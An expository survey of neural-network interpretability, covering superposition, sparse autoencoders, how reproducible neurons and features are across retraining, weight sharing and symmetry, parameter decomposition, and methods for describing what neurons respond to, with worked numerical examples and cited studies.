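A neuron can be well defined and still have no single meaning. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent dogs, invoices and rain. It could use the activations (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for invoices and (0.7, 0.7) for rain. The first neuron then responds to both dogs and rain, and the second to both invoices and rain, so both neurons are polysemantic. Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Superposition works best when features seldom occur together, because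 dogs and invoices at once would give (1, 1), the same pattern as a strong activation of the rain feature.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate the features again. An SAE takes a vector $h$ from the network and computes

$$z = f(W_\text{enc}h + b_\text{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_\text{dec}z + b_\text{dec}$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$ while keeping most of the numbers in $z$ at zero. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. In the example, a successful SAE would have three features, one for each concept.

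An SAE feature fits the definition of a neuron in a layer added to the network. It has incoming weights (a row of $W_\text{enc}$), a nonlinearity, and outgoing weights (a column of $W_\text{dec}$). Like an MLP neuron, it is shared across tokens, with one copy at each. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs with 16,384 features for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream. On a text of 1,024 tokens, one of these SAEs has 16,777,216 feature copies. At most 65,536 of them are active, because the SAE keeps only the 64 largest activations at each token.

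Like ordinary neurons, SAE features can be reordered without changing the SAE's output, and ReLU features can also be rescaled if their outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Training usually fixes the scale by giving each feature's outgoing weights a length of 1.

If the residual stream is rotated, an SAE whose weights are rotated to match gives the same feature activations, so researchers can use SAEs where a network has no neurons. The case for SAEs is weaker in MLP layers, where Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were as compact as circuits made of SAE features.

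### Finding a neuron again in a retrained network

If retraining the same architecture produced the same neurons in a different order, a description of one neuron would apply to every such network. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five separately trained GPT-2 models. For each neuron in one model, they searched all of another model for the most correlated neuron, so differences in order didn't matter. Correlation also ignores differences in scale.

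With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will always match fairly well by chance. To allow for this, they repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons within each layer by a random, approximate rotation. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ in another model, and $\tilde{r}_{ij}$ is the correlation with the mixed version, the excess correlation is

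$$e_i = \max_j r_{ij} - \max_j \tilde{r}_{ij}$$

averaged over the other four models. A neuron counted as universal if $e_i$ exceeded 0.5. For example, a best match of 0.8 and a best chance match of 0.2 give 0.6, which passes.

In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons passed, but only a little over 1% did in GPT-2 medium and in Pythia-160M, another language model. Universal neurons tended to activate rarely and have large weights, and many had clear descriptions. For 18 of the 26 letters, Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons that responded to the letter and to tokens that begin with it.

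They suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons, but the lower share in GPT-2 medium may partly reflect a higher chance level. Excess correlation subtracts one maximum from another, and the maximum expected by chance also changes with the model. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how similar vision and language models are as language models grow, and found that correcting a maximum score for chance can turn a rising trend into a falling one for this reason.

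The share also depends on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to five GPT-2 small models at three points in training, using 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

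More than 80% of the universal neurons at one point were still universal at the next. Nandan and colleagues also ablated neurons, meaning they set the neurons' activations to zero. Ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. The researchers report that ablating all the other neurons changed the predictions little, which would be remarkable because those neurons make up about 94% of the total. This result needs independent confirmation.

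Retraining an SAE on the same network does not fully reproduce its features either. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if both the incoming and the outgoing weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% were shared, and only 30% were shared with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

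Across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features still had convincing descriptions, so a clear description doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations were less consistent than those that use ReLU with a penalty on activity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of features shared.

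Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies used different networks, layers and numbers of features, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only similar outgoing weights for a match.

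Removing the unstable features damaged the network much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

The individual unstable features changed from one SAE to the next, but together they covered much the same region of the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs often find the same region but divide it differently. For example, two SAEs might find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of axes. A claim about the plane could then hold for both SAEs even if a claim about one axis held for only one.

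These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 1–5% for neurons. Gurnee and colleagues retrained the entire language model, which could change both what it represented and which neurons represented it. The SAE studies show how much the features vary when the model being explained stays the same.

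## Whether weight sharing makes a network easier to understand

A description of one neuron often doesn't apply to a retrained network. Within a single network, weight sharing seems more helpful, because a description of one copy of a neuron might hold for all the others. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists weight sharing as one of six advantages that make artificial networks easier to understand than brains, and he considers it underappreciated.

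### One study for every copy

Olah argues that a researcher has to study each filter only once, because all copies of a filter have the same weights and the weights determine what a copy detects. A researcher who finds out what one copy detects therefore knows what all of them detect.

He estimates that in networks trained on ImageNet photographs, weight sharing often reduces the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has about 1,000 neurons for early vision, even on a broad definition, compared with about 150 million in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. Researchers can study 1,000 neurons one by one and share what they learn. For example, they know InceptionV1's neuron 4c:447 as a car detector. That label gives a layer and a channel but no position,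 so it refers to a unit shared across positions.

A factor of 10,000 requires a feature map with at least 100 × 100 positions. The first layer of the 2012 ImageNet winner had 3,025 positions, and strides and pooling make later maps smaller. Weight sharing also explains only part of the difference from V1, and the rest comes from the network being smaller. With 10,000 copies each, 1,000 filters would make 10 million copies, which is 15 times fewer than V1's 150 million neurons.

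The first premise holds by construction, except in unusual cases such as the zip-code network, which has separate biases. The second is less certain, but the argument is appealing enough that researchers have looked for similar savings elsewhere.

### Copies that training makes on its own

Convolution copies a detector to every position but not to other angles. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that InceptionV1 learns many rotated versions of its detectors. One family consists of ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation. When the image rotates, the activations move approximately from one member of the family to the next.

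Rotated families are most common in the early layers. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs are more common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. In other families, the units differ in colour. Some units respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, and these vary in both hue and angle. Swapping the two hues has the same effect as turning the detector by 180 degrees.

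The members of a family are separate shared units, each with its own weights and its own copy at every position. But their weights follow a pattern. Let $T$ be a transformation, such as a rotation, that turns each unit into another member of its family. Then the weights from unit $a$ to unit $b$ satisfy, approximately,

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

Convolution enforces this rule for shifts. In InceptionV1, the rule also holds roughly for rotations, reflections and changes of hue, although nothing in the architecture requires it. For example, curve detectors in one layer excite those with the same orientation in the next layer and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. If each layer has ten curve detectors, there are 100 pairs to examine. If the rule held exactly, the connection would depend only on the angle between the two detectors, leaving ten cases.

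Olah and colleagues compare a family to an inlined function, a piece of code that a compiler pastes in wherever the program uses it. Someone reverse engineering the program who notices the repetition has to understand that code only once. Weight sharing by design is more like a function that the programmer writes once and calls from many places. Olah describes weight sharing similarly in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which he calls a rough note. He also writes there that families can simplify circuits in early vision by as much as 50 times, but gives no calculation.

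To test whether the families were real, Olah and colleagues built a network loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated versions each, and the other half to respond the same way at every angle. The network classified images very poorly because they had not tuned it. Even so, one of its layers contained counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur that parts in a particular direction. The researchers had expected this result, and it is some evidence that the families are real, though they also identified the counterparts by looking at them.

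Researchers can be less certain about families of neurons that arise in training than about those built in by weight sharing. They have to search the neurons for these families, and a family may be missing one version. One member may also have slightly different connections from the rest, so a description of the family could be wrong about that member.

### When symmetry has to reach every layer

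A theorem by Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues may explain why such families appear. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) considers networks that respect a symmetry as a whole, such as a classifier whose answer never changes when the image is mirrored. It also assumes that the network is identifiable, meaning that any other weights that compute the same function differ only by harmless changes, such as a reordering of the neurons. It proves that every layer of such a network must also respect the symmetry, apart from neurons that play no part in the computation.

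The first layer of the mirror-proof classifier shows how the proof works. Let $W$ hold the layer's weights, with one filter per row, and let $M$ be the matrix that mirrors an image $x$. For the mirrored image, the weighted sums are $W(Mx) = (WM)x$. These are the sums that the original image would give if every filter were mirrored instead. Mirroring the image doesn't change the classifier's answer, so a network with first-layer weights $WM$ computes the same function as the original. By identifiability, the two sets of weights can differ only in their order:

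$$WM = PW$$

where $P$ reorders the rows. Each filter must therefore be symmetric or have a mirror-image partner in the same layer. If one neuron has the weights (2, −1, 0), another must have (0, −1, 2), while a neuron with weights (1, 3, 1) needs no partner. With the hyperbolic tangent as the nonlinearity, $P$ can also change signs, so the partner could have the weights (0, 1, −2).

The identifiability assumption limits what the theorem covers. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with the hyperbolic tangent and several other nonlinearities, but it remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that $f(x) - f(-x) = x$ for ReLU, so a pair of neurons with opposite weights can pass a number through unchanged. For an input of −3, the pair gives 0 − 3 = −3. GeLU has the same property. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry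 a layer's input past the layer, as the residual stream does, so it doesn't apply to standard transformers. Nor does it strictly explain the families in InceptionV1, which uses ReLU and has no exact rotational symmetry.

Small experiments by Shahverdi and colleagues show both the effect and the obstacle. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and during the second half of training penalised them for treating an image and its mirror image differently. They inspected the 64 filters in each network's first layer. With the hyperbolic tangent, the networks encoded the symmetry through symmetric filters and filters with mirrored partners, some of them with reversed signs. With GeLU, many filters instead had a partner with opposite weights, especially in a network trained to reproduce its input. One would expect such pairs if they were passing numbers through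 unchanged.

They also trained a network with eight attention heads. When they mirrored the input, most heads' attention patterns were mirrored too, but two heads swapped roles. A description of what one of those two heads does may therefore apply to the other when the input is mirrored.

### Networks that do not have to share

Researchers have also removed weight sharing to see what it contributes. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning in the Machine* because exact sharing is implausible in brains, where separate connections would have to keep identical strengths. They compared convolutional networks with "free" networks of the same design, except that each position had its own filter weights. Both kinds ended in fully connected layers.

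They trained the networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. In some runs, they shifted the training images by random amounts. The table gives the percentage of held-out images that the networks classified correctly, first for ordinary images and then for images shifted by up to 25% of their width and height.

| Training images | Ordinary images, shared weights | Ordinary images, free weights | Shifted images, shared weights | Shifted images, free weights |
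|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no shifts | 99.1 | 98.8 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| MNIST, shifts up to 30% | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, no shifts | 67.1 | 64.7 | 44.5 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, shifts up to 30% | 77.4 | 72.0 | 73.9 | 68.4 |

Ott and colleagues conclude that weight sharing is useful but not necessary, and that free networks can match convolutional ones if the training images include enough shifts. The MNIST results nearly support the second claim, but it is too strong for CIFAR-10, where the free network was about five percentage points behind after training on shifted images.

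The results from training without shifted digits also bear on Olah's second premise. The convolutional network applied the same filters at every position, yet it misclassified most shifted digits, probably because its fully connected layers had not learned to handle strokes in unfamiliar places. Being able to detect a feature at every position did not ensure that the network used it consistently.

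The free networks came to share weights approximately when trained on shifted images. Ott and colleagues measured the distance between the weights of the same filter at different positions. These weights grew more alike during training if the images were shifted, especially with larger shifts, but grew further apart if they were not. Rotating the images instead did not make the weights more alike.

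Interpretability researchers still have more work to do on a network without weight sharing, because they would have to show that the units at two positions match before applying one description to both.

### What the same weights leave open

The second premise is true in the narrow sense that the incoming weights, bias and nonlinearity determine the activation that any input vector produces. But whether two copies detect the same thing in the image or text also depends on what their input vectors represent.

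The premise is reliable for a filter in the first convolutional layer, because the filter's input is a patch of pixels. It is less reliable in a transformer, where two copies of a neuron can activate differently at the same word, as with the GPT-2 neuron that responds after commas.

The premise also concerns only a copy's input. Two copies that detect the same stroke can still count towards different digits, as in the zip-code network.

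In his note on biology, Olah compares a network's weights to DNA, and neurons with tied weights to cells that all have the same DNA. In a convolutional network, the designer decides how the neurons interact, whereas a transformer learns much of this structure. Olah uses the comparison to explain how repeated structure can develop, but it also suggests a limit to his argument about interpretability. A nerve cell and a liver cell have the same DNA but do very different work, so a biologist who understands the DNA knows only some of what each cell does.

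Studying a shared unit once therefore explains the most in early vision, where inputs have a fixed meaning and neighbouring copies usually feed the next layer in the same way. In a language model, one study can show which input vectors activate a neuron, but we have to look at the rest of the network to find out what those vectors mean and what happens to the neuron's output.

### Two different networks with a matrix in common

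In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how little we can learn from one part of a transformer on its own. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". A program can check the nesting by keeping a stack of open brackets and removing the most recent one when its matching closing bracket appears. Earlier researchers had found transformers whose attention seemed to follow such a stack.

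One of their theorems applies to transformers in general. For any small transformer, one can almost certainly approximate its function by taking a larger transformer with random weights and setting some of those weights to zero. The larger transformer has four times as many layers. Half of them compute the approximation, and the other half only need to pass their input along.

These idle layers can be at any depth, so for any weight matrix in the large transformer, there are two ways to remove weights that leave this matrix identical but produce different functions. A chain of two layers that each multiply by one number illustrates this. With weights 2 and 0.5, the chain returns its input unchanged, and with weights 2 and 3, it multiplies the input by 6. The first weight is the same in both, so we can't tell from it alone which function the chain computes.

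Trained networks differed widely too. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, starting from 40 sets of random weights. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. For one string of 16 brackets, they summed the squared differences between the models' second-layer attention patterns. The average was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they restricted the first layer's output to each bracket's type and depth, so the variation depends on the network's design. They also showed that a transformer can solve the task while paying equal attention to every earlier token, in which case its attention pattern contains no information about the brackets.

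A measure that combined several parts of the network was more informative. Once a bracket pair is closed, it shouldn't affect later predictions, so the contributions of the opening and closing brackets should cancel. Models in which they came closer to cancelling did better on strings about 16 times longer than those in training.

The theorem proves only that misleading matrices exist, and the random networks in its proof may be very different from trained ones. Wen and colleagues also say that their findings don't contradict research that traces whole circuits. The theorem is compatible with Olah's argument too, because that argument concerns what a filter detects in its own input. But the theorem does show that knowing what one part does isn't enough to know how the network uses that part.

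### Dividing shared weights into components

Some researchers have responded by dividing the weights differently. A layer's weight matrix $W$ has one row for each neuron, but rows are only one way to split it. Parameter decomposition looks for a sum of simpler matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

in which component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ from its input and writes the direction $u_c$ to its output. If each $u_c$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the components are just the neurons' rows. Other choices can cut across neurons. For example, if two neurons have weights (1, 0) and (2, 0), both read only the first input. One component with $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, 2)$ then describes them together.

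*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for good components. The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, only a few should matter for any one input, and removing any combination of the others should not affect the output. An earlier version of the method, from 2025, tested random combinations. The new version, VPD, searches for the combinations whose removal damages the output most, so its components have to pass a harder test.

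The components are shared across tokens, as neurons are. With $x_t$ as the layer's input at token $t$, component $c$ contributes

$$g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

where $g_{t,c}$ indicates how much the component matters at that token. A component therefore has a copy at every token, but the method tries to keep most of these copies unnecessary. If one neuron's weights serve different purposes in different contexts, the decomposition might assign those purposes to different components.

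Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that many components were interpretable and that those in attention layers usually spanned several heads. One pair worked together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also used the components to edit by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions. This tests their account of what the weights do, because an edit based on a wrong account would probably have failed.

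However, many decompositions can fit the same matrix. The matrix that leaves a two-number vector unchanged is the sum of a component that copies the first number and one that copies the second. It is equally the sum of a component that keeps the numbers' average and one that keeps their differences from it:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

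*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) uses the model's activations to choose among the possibilities. Its method, ASPD, learns a set of activation features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one weight component. The component runs only at tokens where its feature is active.

They compared ASPD with VPD on one weight matrix from each of three pretrained models. In one test, a language model was given four text examples on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. For the matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 62% with ASPD's components and 20% with VPD's, the same as random guessing. VPD's components also overlapped more. On average, two of them were both active at 44% of the tokens where either was active, compared with 3% for ASPD's.

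VPD's success on a four-layer model thus did not carry over to that matrix, though Cao and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and tested only one matrix per model. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that unused components be removable in any combination without changing the model's behavior, because adding it gave mixed or worse results. ASPD's components are easier to describe, but there is less assurance that the model would behave the same without the supposedly unused ones.

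### Explaining one weight at a time

The smallest possible unit is a single weight, but studying every weight would cancel much of the effort that weight sharing saves. GPT-2 small, for example, has 36,864 MLP neurons but 28,311,552 incoming weights for them (36,864 × 768). Most weights in ordinary models also seem to have no clear role of their own.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried the idea on models whose training forced about 98% or 99% of the weights to zero. They automated the work because even these models have tens of thousands of nonzero weights. They set each sampled weight to zero in turn, at every token, and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short programs, each meant to identify the tokens at which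 the weight matters.

To score a program, they restored the weight only at the tokens it picked out. Let $E_0$ be the intact model's prediction error, $E_\varnothing$ the error without the weight, and $E_f$ the error with the weight restored where program $f$ says it matters. The recovery is

$$R_f = 1 - \frac{E_f - E_0}{E_\varnothing - E_0}$$

They also calculated the recovery $R_{\neg f}$ from restoring the weight at all the other tokens, which should be small. The score is the lower of $R_f$ and $1 - R_{\neg f}$. Suppose the error is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. If restoring the weight at the chosen tokens lowers the error to 2.01, $R_f$ is 0.9. If restoring it at all the other tokens lowers the error only to 2.08, $R_{\neg f}$ is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight passed if its best program scored at least 0.75 and picked out at most half of all tokens.

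The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new samples of text had to be reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
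| Ordinary, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse models did better in every column, and the ranking stayed the same when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the threshold or the language model that wrote the programs. The exact figures are less certain, because changing the language model shifted them by up to about 30 percentage points, and the 12–31% range in the paper's abstract doesn't match the strictest results.

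Single weights sometimes revealed distinctions that a neuron's activation hid. One neuron in the code model responded to numbers and had nine nonzero incoming weights. Some mattered for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responded to verbs of speaking had 86 nonzero incoming weights. Among the 20 with the strongest effects, six seemed to raise its activation for words such as "whispered", and three seemed to lower it for verbs of thinking. Others depended on punctuation. Not all of these descriptions passed the threshold, so the groups are partly a matter of judgement.

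Another weight in the code model shows why fixed weights don't guarantee a fixed role. It belongs to a circuit for closing quotation marks and makes the model less likely to predict a closing mark while a string is still open. The same mark can open or close a string, and only the earlier tokens show which. The best program that could examine only the current token scored −0.98, while the best that could also look back at up to eight earlier tokens scored 0.83.

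Most of the successful programs only checked for particular tokens or their immediate neighbours. The programs could not test for meaning or track a long passage, so some of the weights for which no program succeeded may have roles that a richer description would capture. Even a successful program shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation at those tokens.

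## Describing what a neuron responds to when it has many activations

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually look for the inputs that activate it most. This is simple for a fully connected neuron, which gives one activation per input. A shared unit may give 3,025 activations for one image or 1,024 for one text, so researchers must combine them or choose among them before ranking the inputs. Different methods can lead to different descriptions of the same unit.

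### Combining activations across positions

Suppose an input has four positions. Unit A's activations there are 8, 0, 0 and 0, and unit B's are 3, 3, 3 and 3.

| Summary of the four activations | Unit A | Unit B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8 | 3 | A |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | B |
| First position only | 8 | 3 | A |
| Second position only | 0 | 3 | B |
| Share of positions above 1 | 25% | 100% | B |
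| Share of positions above 5 | 25% | 0% | A |

Taking the maximum favours a unit that responds strongly in one place, while taking the mean favours one that responds moderately everywhere. Using one fixed position makes sense if that position has a special role, as the last token does in predicting the next one, but it ignores the other copies. The methods in the last two rows treat every position as a separate sample, which keeps all the information but makes the ranking depend on the threshold.

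The same problem arises when comparing a single neuron's activations on two inputs. If the two sets of activations came from two texts, the first text would rank higher by maximum activation and the second would rank higher by mean activation. The choice of measure would therefore change which text people used to describe the neuron.

Text length also affects the mean and the maximum. Adding four positions with zero activation to the first text halves its mean to 1 but leaves its maximum at 8. Longer texts still tend to have higher maximums, because they have more positions where a high value could occur. If a neuron fires strongly at a random 1% of tokens, the chance of at least one strong activation is about 10% in a 10-token text and 63% in a 100-token text. Researchers can avoid this bias by cutting texts into excerpts of equal length.

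### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation creates an image that activates a unit strongly instead of searching for one. Feucht and Bau describe a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$. The condition fixes the image's overall size at $\rho$, since otherwise making the pixel values larger could raise the activation without limit.

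In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase an objective. The objective can be one copy's activation, $a[x, y, c']$, or the combined activations of a whole channel, such as $\sum_{x,y} a[x, y, c']$. They used the channel objective for most of their images.

The input that maximises one copy of a filter can differ from the input that maximises the whole channel. Suppose a filter with weights [−1, 1] and ReLU slides along a row of six pixels with values between 0 and 1. The middle copy's activation is highest when its left pixel is 0 and its right pixel is 1, and the other four pixels don't affect it. The channel's total is highest for the row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, which gives activations of 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 3. A single edge, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, gives a total of 1.

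The single-copy objective therefore produces one edge, and the channel objective produces stripes. Someone who saw only the stripes might call the filter a stripe detector, although each copy responds to a single edge. In larger networks, a single-copy image also tends to show one pattern inside that copy's receptive field, while a channel image tends to repeat the pattern across the picture. Feucht and Bau note that a study of CLIP, which found a neuron for Spider-Man, includes both kinds of image.

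Neither an image optimised for a whole channel nor one optimised for a single copy is likely to reveal a filter that behaves differently at the border. Copies at the border contribute only part of a channel's total, and a single-copy image shows only the chosen position. Simple optimisation also tends to produce meaningless fine-grained noise. To prevent this, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shift, rescale and slightly rotate the image at each of 2,560 steps. They also pad it at each step to avoid artefacts at the edge, but this may remove real edge effects too. A researcher who suspects such effects could optimise one image for a copy at the edge and another for a copy at the centre, both without padding, and compare them.

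Another weakness is that optimisation usually gives only one extreme example. The optimised image for one unit seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images at once, with an objective that also favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, though they included a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

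To measure how much two images differ, they compared

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a[x, y, i]\; a[x, y, j]$$

for every pair of channels $i$ and $j$. This sum records which channels are active together but not where. Two images with the same textures in different places count as nearly identical, so the method encourages variety in content but not in position.

### Network Dissection

Network Dissection, the method that Bau and colleagues used to test rotated channels, treats every position as a separate sample. It counts the top 0.5% of a channel's activations as active, which fixes the number of active positions but not the number of images that contain them. With 10,000 images and 13 × 13 positions per channel, a channel has 1,690,000 activations, of which 8,450 exceed the threshold. These could fill the entire grid in 50 images or occupy a single position in each of 8,450 images.

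Bau and colleagues then enlarged each grid of activations to the size of the labelled image, placing each activation at the centre of its copy's receptive field and interpolating between them. The pixels at or above the threshold formed a mask, which they scored by its overlap with each labelled concept. They counted only images with at least one label in the same category as the concept, such as objects or textures. If a mask covers 100 pixels in total, a concept covers 200, and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60/240 = 0.25, well above the 0.04 needed for a label.

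People checked the labels by looking at 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, but only for channels whose meaning human raters had already agreed on. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The automatic labels did worse there partly because the list of concepts had few words for simple patterns.

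This procedure can hide differences in how a channel responds at different positions. If a channel's mask covers exactly the lamps in the left half of each image, and those lamps make up half of the total lamp area, its score is 0.5. It would be labelled a lamp detector, and the label would not show that it ignores lamps on the right. Even a channel that marked only 5% of the lamp area would get the label if it marked nothing else. Bau and colleagues also merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top", so the method has no separate labels for left and right legs.

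Feucht and Bau describe a later study that uses the top 1% of activations and has a separate network label the image regions, so researchers can use unlabelled images. Pooling positions this way can still hide where a channel responds. One remedy would be to calculate the score separately for the border and the centre.

### Automatic explanations of language-model neurons

In language models, researchers usually describe a neuron by reading the texts that activate it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this by having GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*, GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation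 at every token of some test excerpts. The usual score was the correlation between predicted and true activations over all the tokens.

Accounts differ on how many excerpts GPT-4 read. Atkinson and Feucht give the top 20 of 50,000, whereas *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives five excerpts of 64 tokens. Either way, the explanation came from a tiny part of the neuron's activity. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147.

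Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, made the method cheaper and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked excerpts by each neuron's maximum activation over positions. Because the model's gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, they made a separate ranking for the most negative values. They gave an explainer model 10 to 20 top excerpts with the most active tokens highlighted, and it generated 25 descriptions. They then used a smaller model, trained to predict activations from descriptions, to select the best one.

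Five candidate descriptions of one neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned technical information. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 on a sample of neurons that a person also described, and the person's descriptions averaged 0.55. This doesn't prove that the automatic ones were better, because the researchers had selected them with the same kind of score.

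Newer methods account for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits GPT-4o's first explanation into separate conditions, groups similar ones and revises each group's description up to five times. An earlier description of one Llama neuron listed American cities associated with universities. NeuronScope produced three descriptions: the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and towns in general.

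Average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across four layers in each of three models, and revision raised them by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. Liu and colleagues studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so these scores are weak evidence about neurons that rarely fire.

Other recent methods use a simpler task than predicting every activation. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion, a judge model reads a feature's description and lists the excerpts in which the feature should activate on at least one token. This amounts to taking the maximum activation in each excerpt and applying a threshold. With a threshold below 3, units A and B from the first example would both count as active, although one responds at a single token and the other at all four.

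*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies features from crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, instead has GPT-4o judge individual tokens. For each feature, GPT-4o gets 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones, each with five tokens of context on either side. This tests whether a description fits a particular token, but the context leaves out any cause more than five tokens back.

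### Rare contexts and first tokens

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 produce words and phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. They also collected strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. For strings of several tokens, they used the maximum activation.

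On average, the neurons activated for 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. The second figure may somewhat understate the explanations' quality, because any activation above zero counted. Even so, a high score on top excerpts did not ensure that an explanation held elsewhere.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the reason with a neuron that activates only for "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five top excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts contain "2000", so they fit the explanation. If 1% of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

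$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

The error would therefore usually go unnoticed. Testing "2001" directly, as Huang and colleagues did, would reveal it.

One neuron in the study had the explanation "days of the week". It activated for "Wednesday" in the middle of a sentence but not for "Thursday" at the start of another. The neuron may distinguish between the two days, or it may behave differently at the start of a text. Testing both words in both positions would help separate these possibilities.

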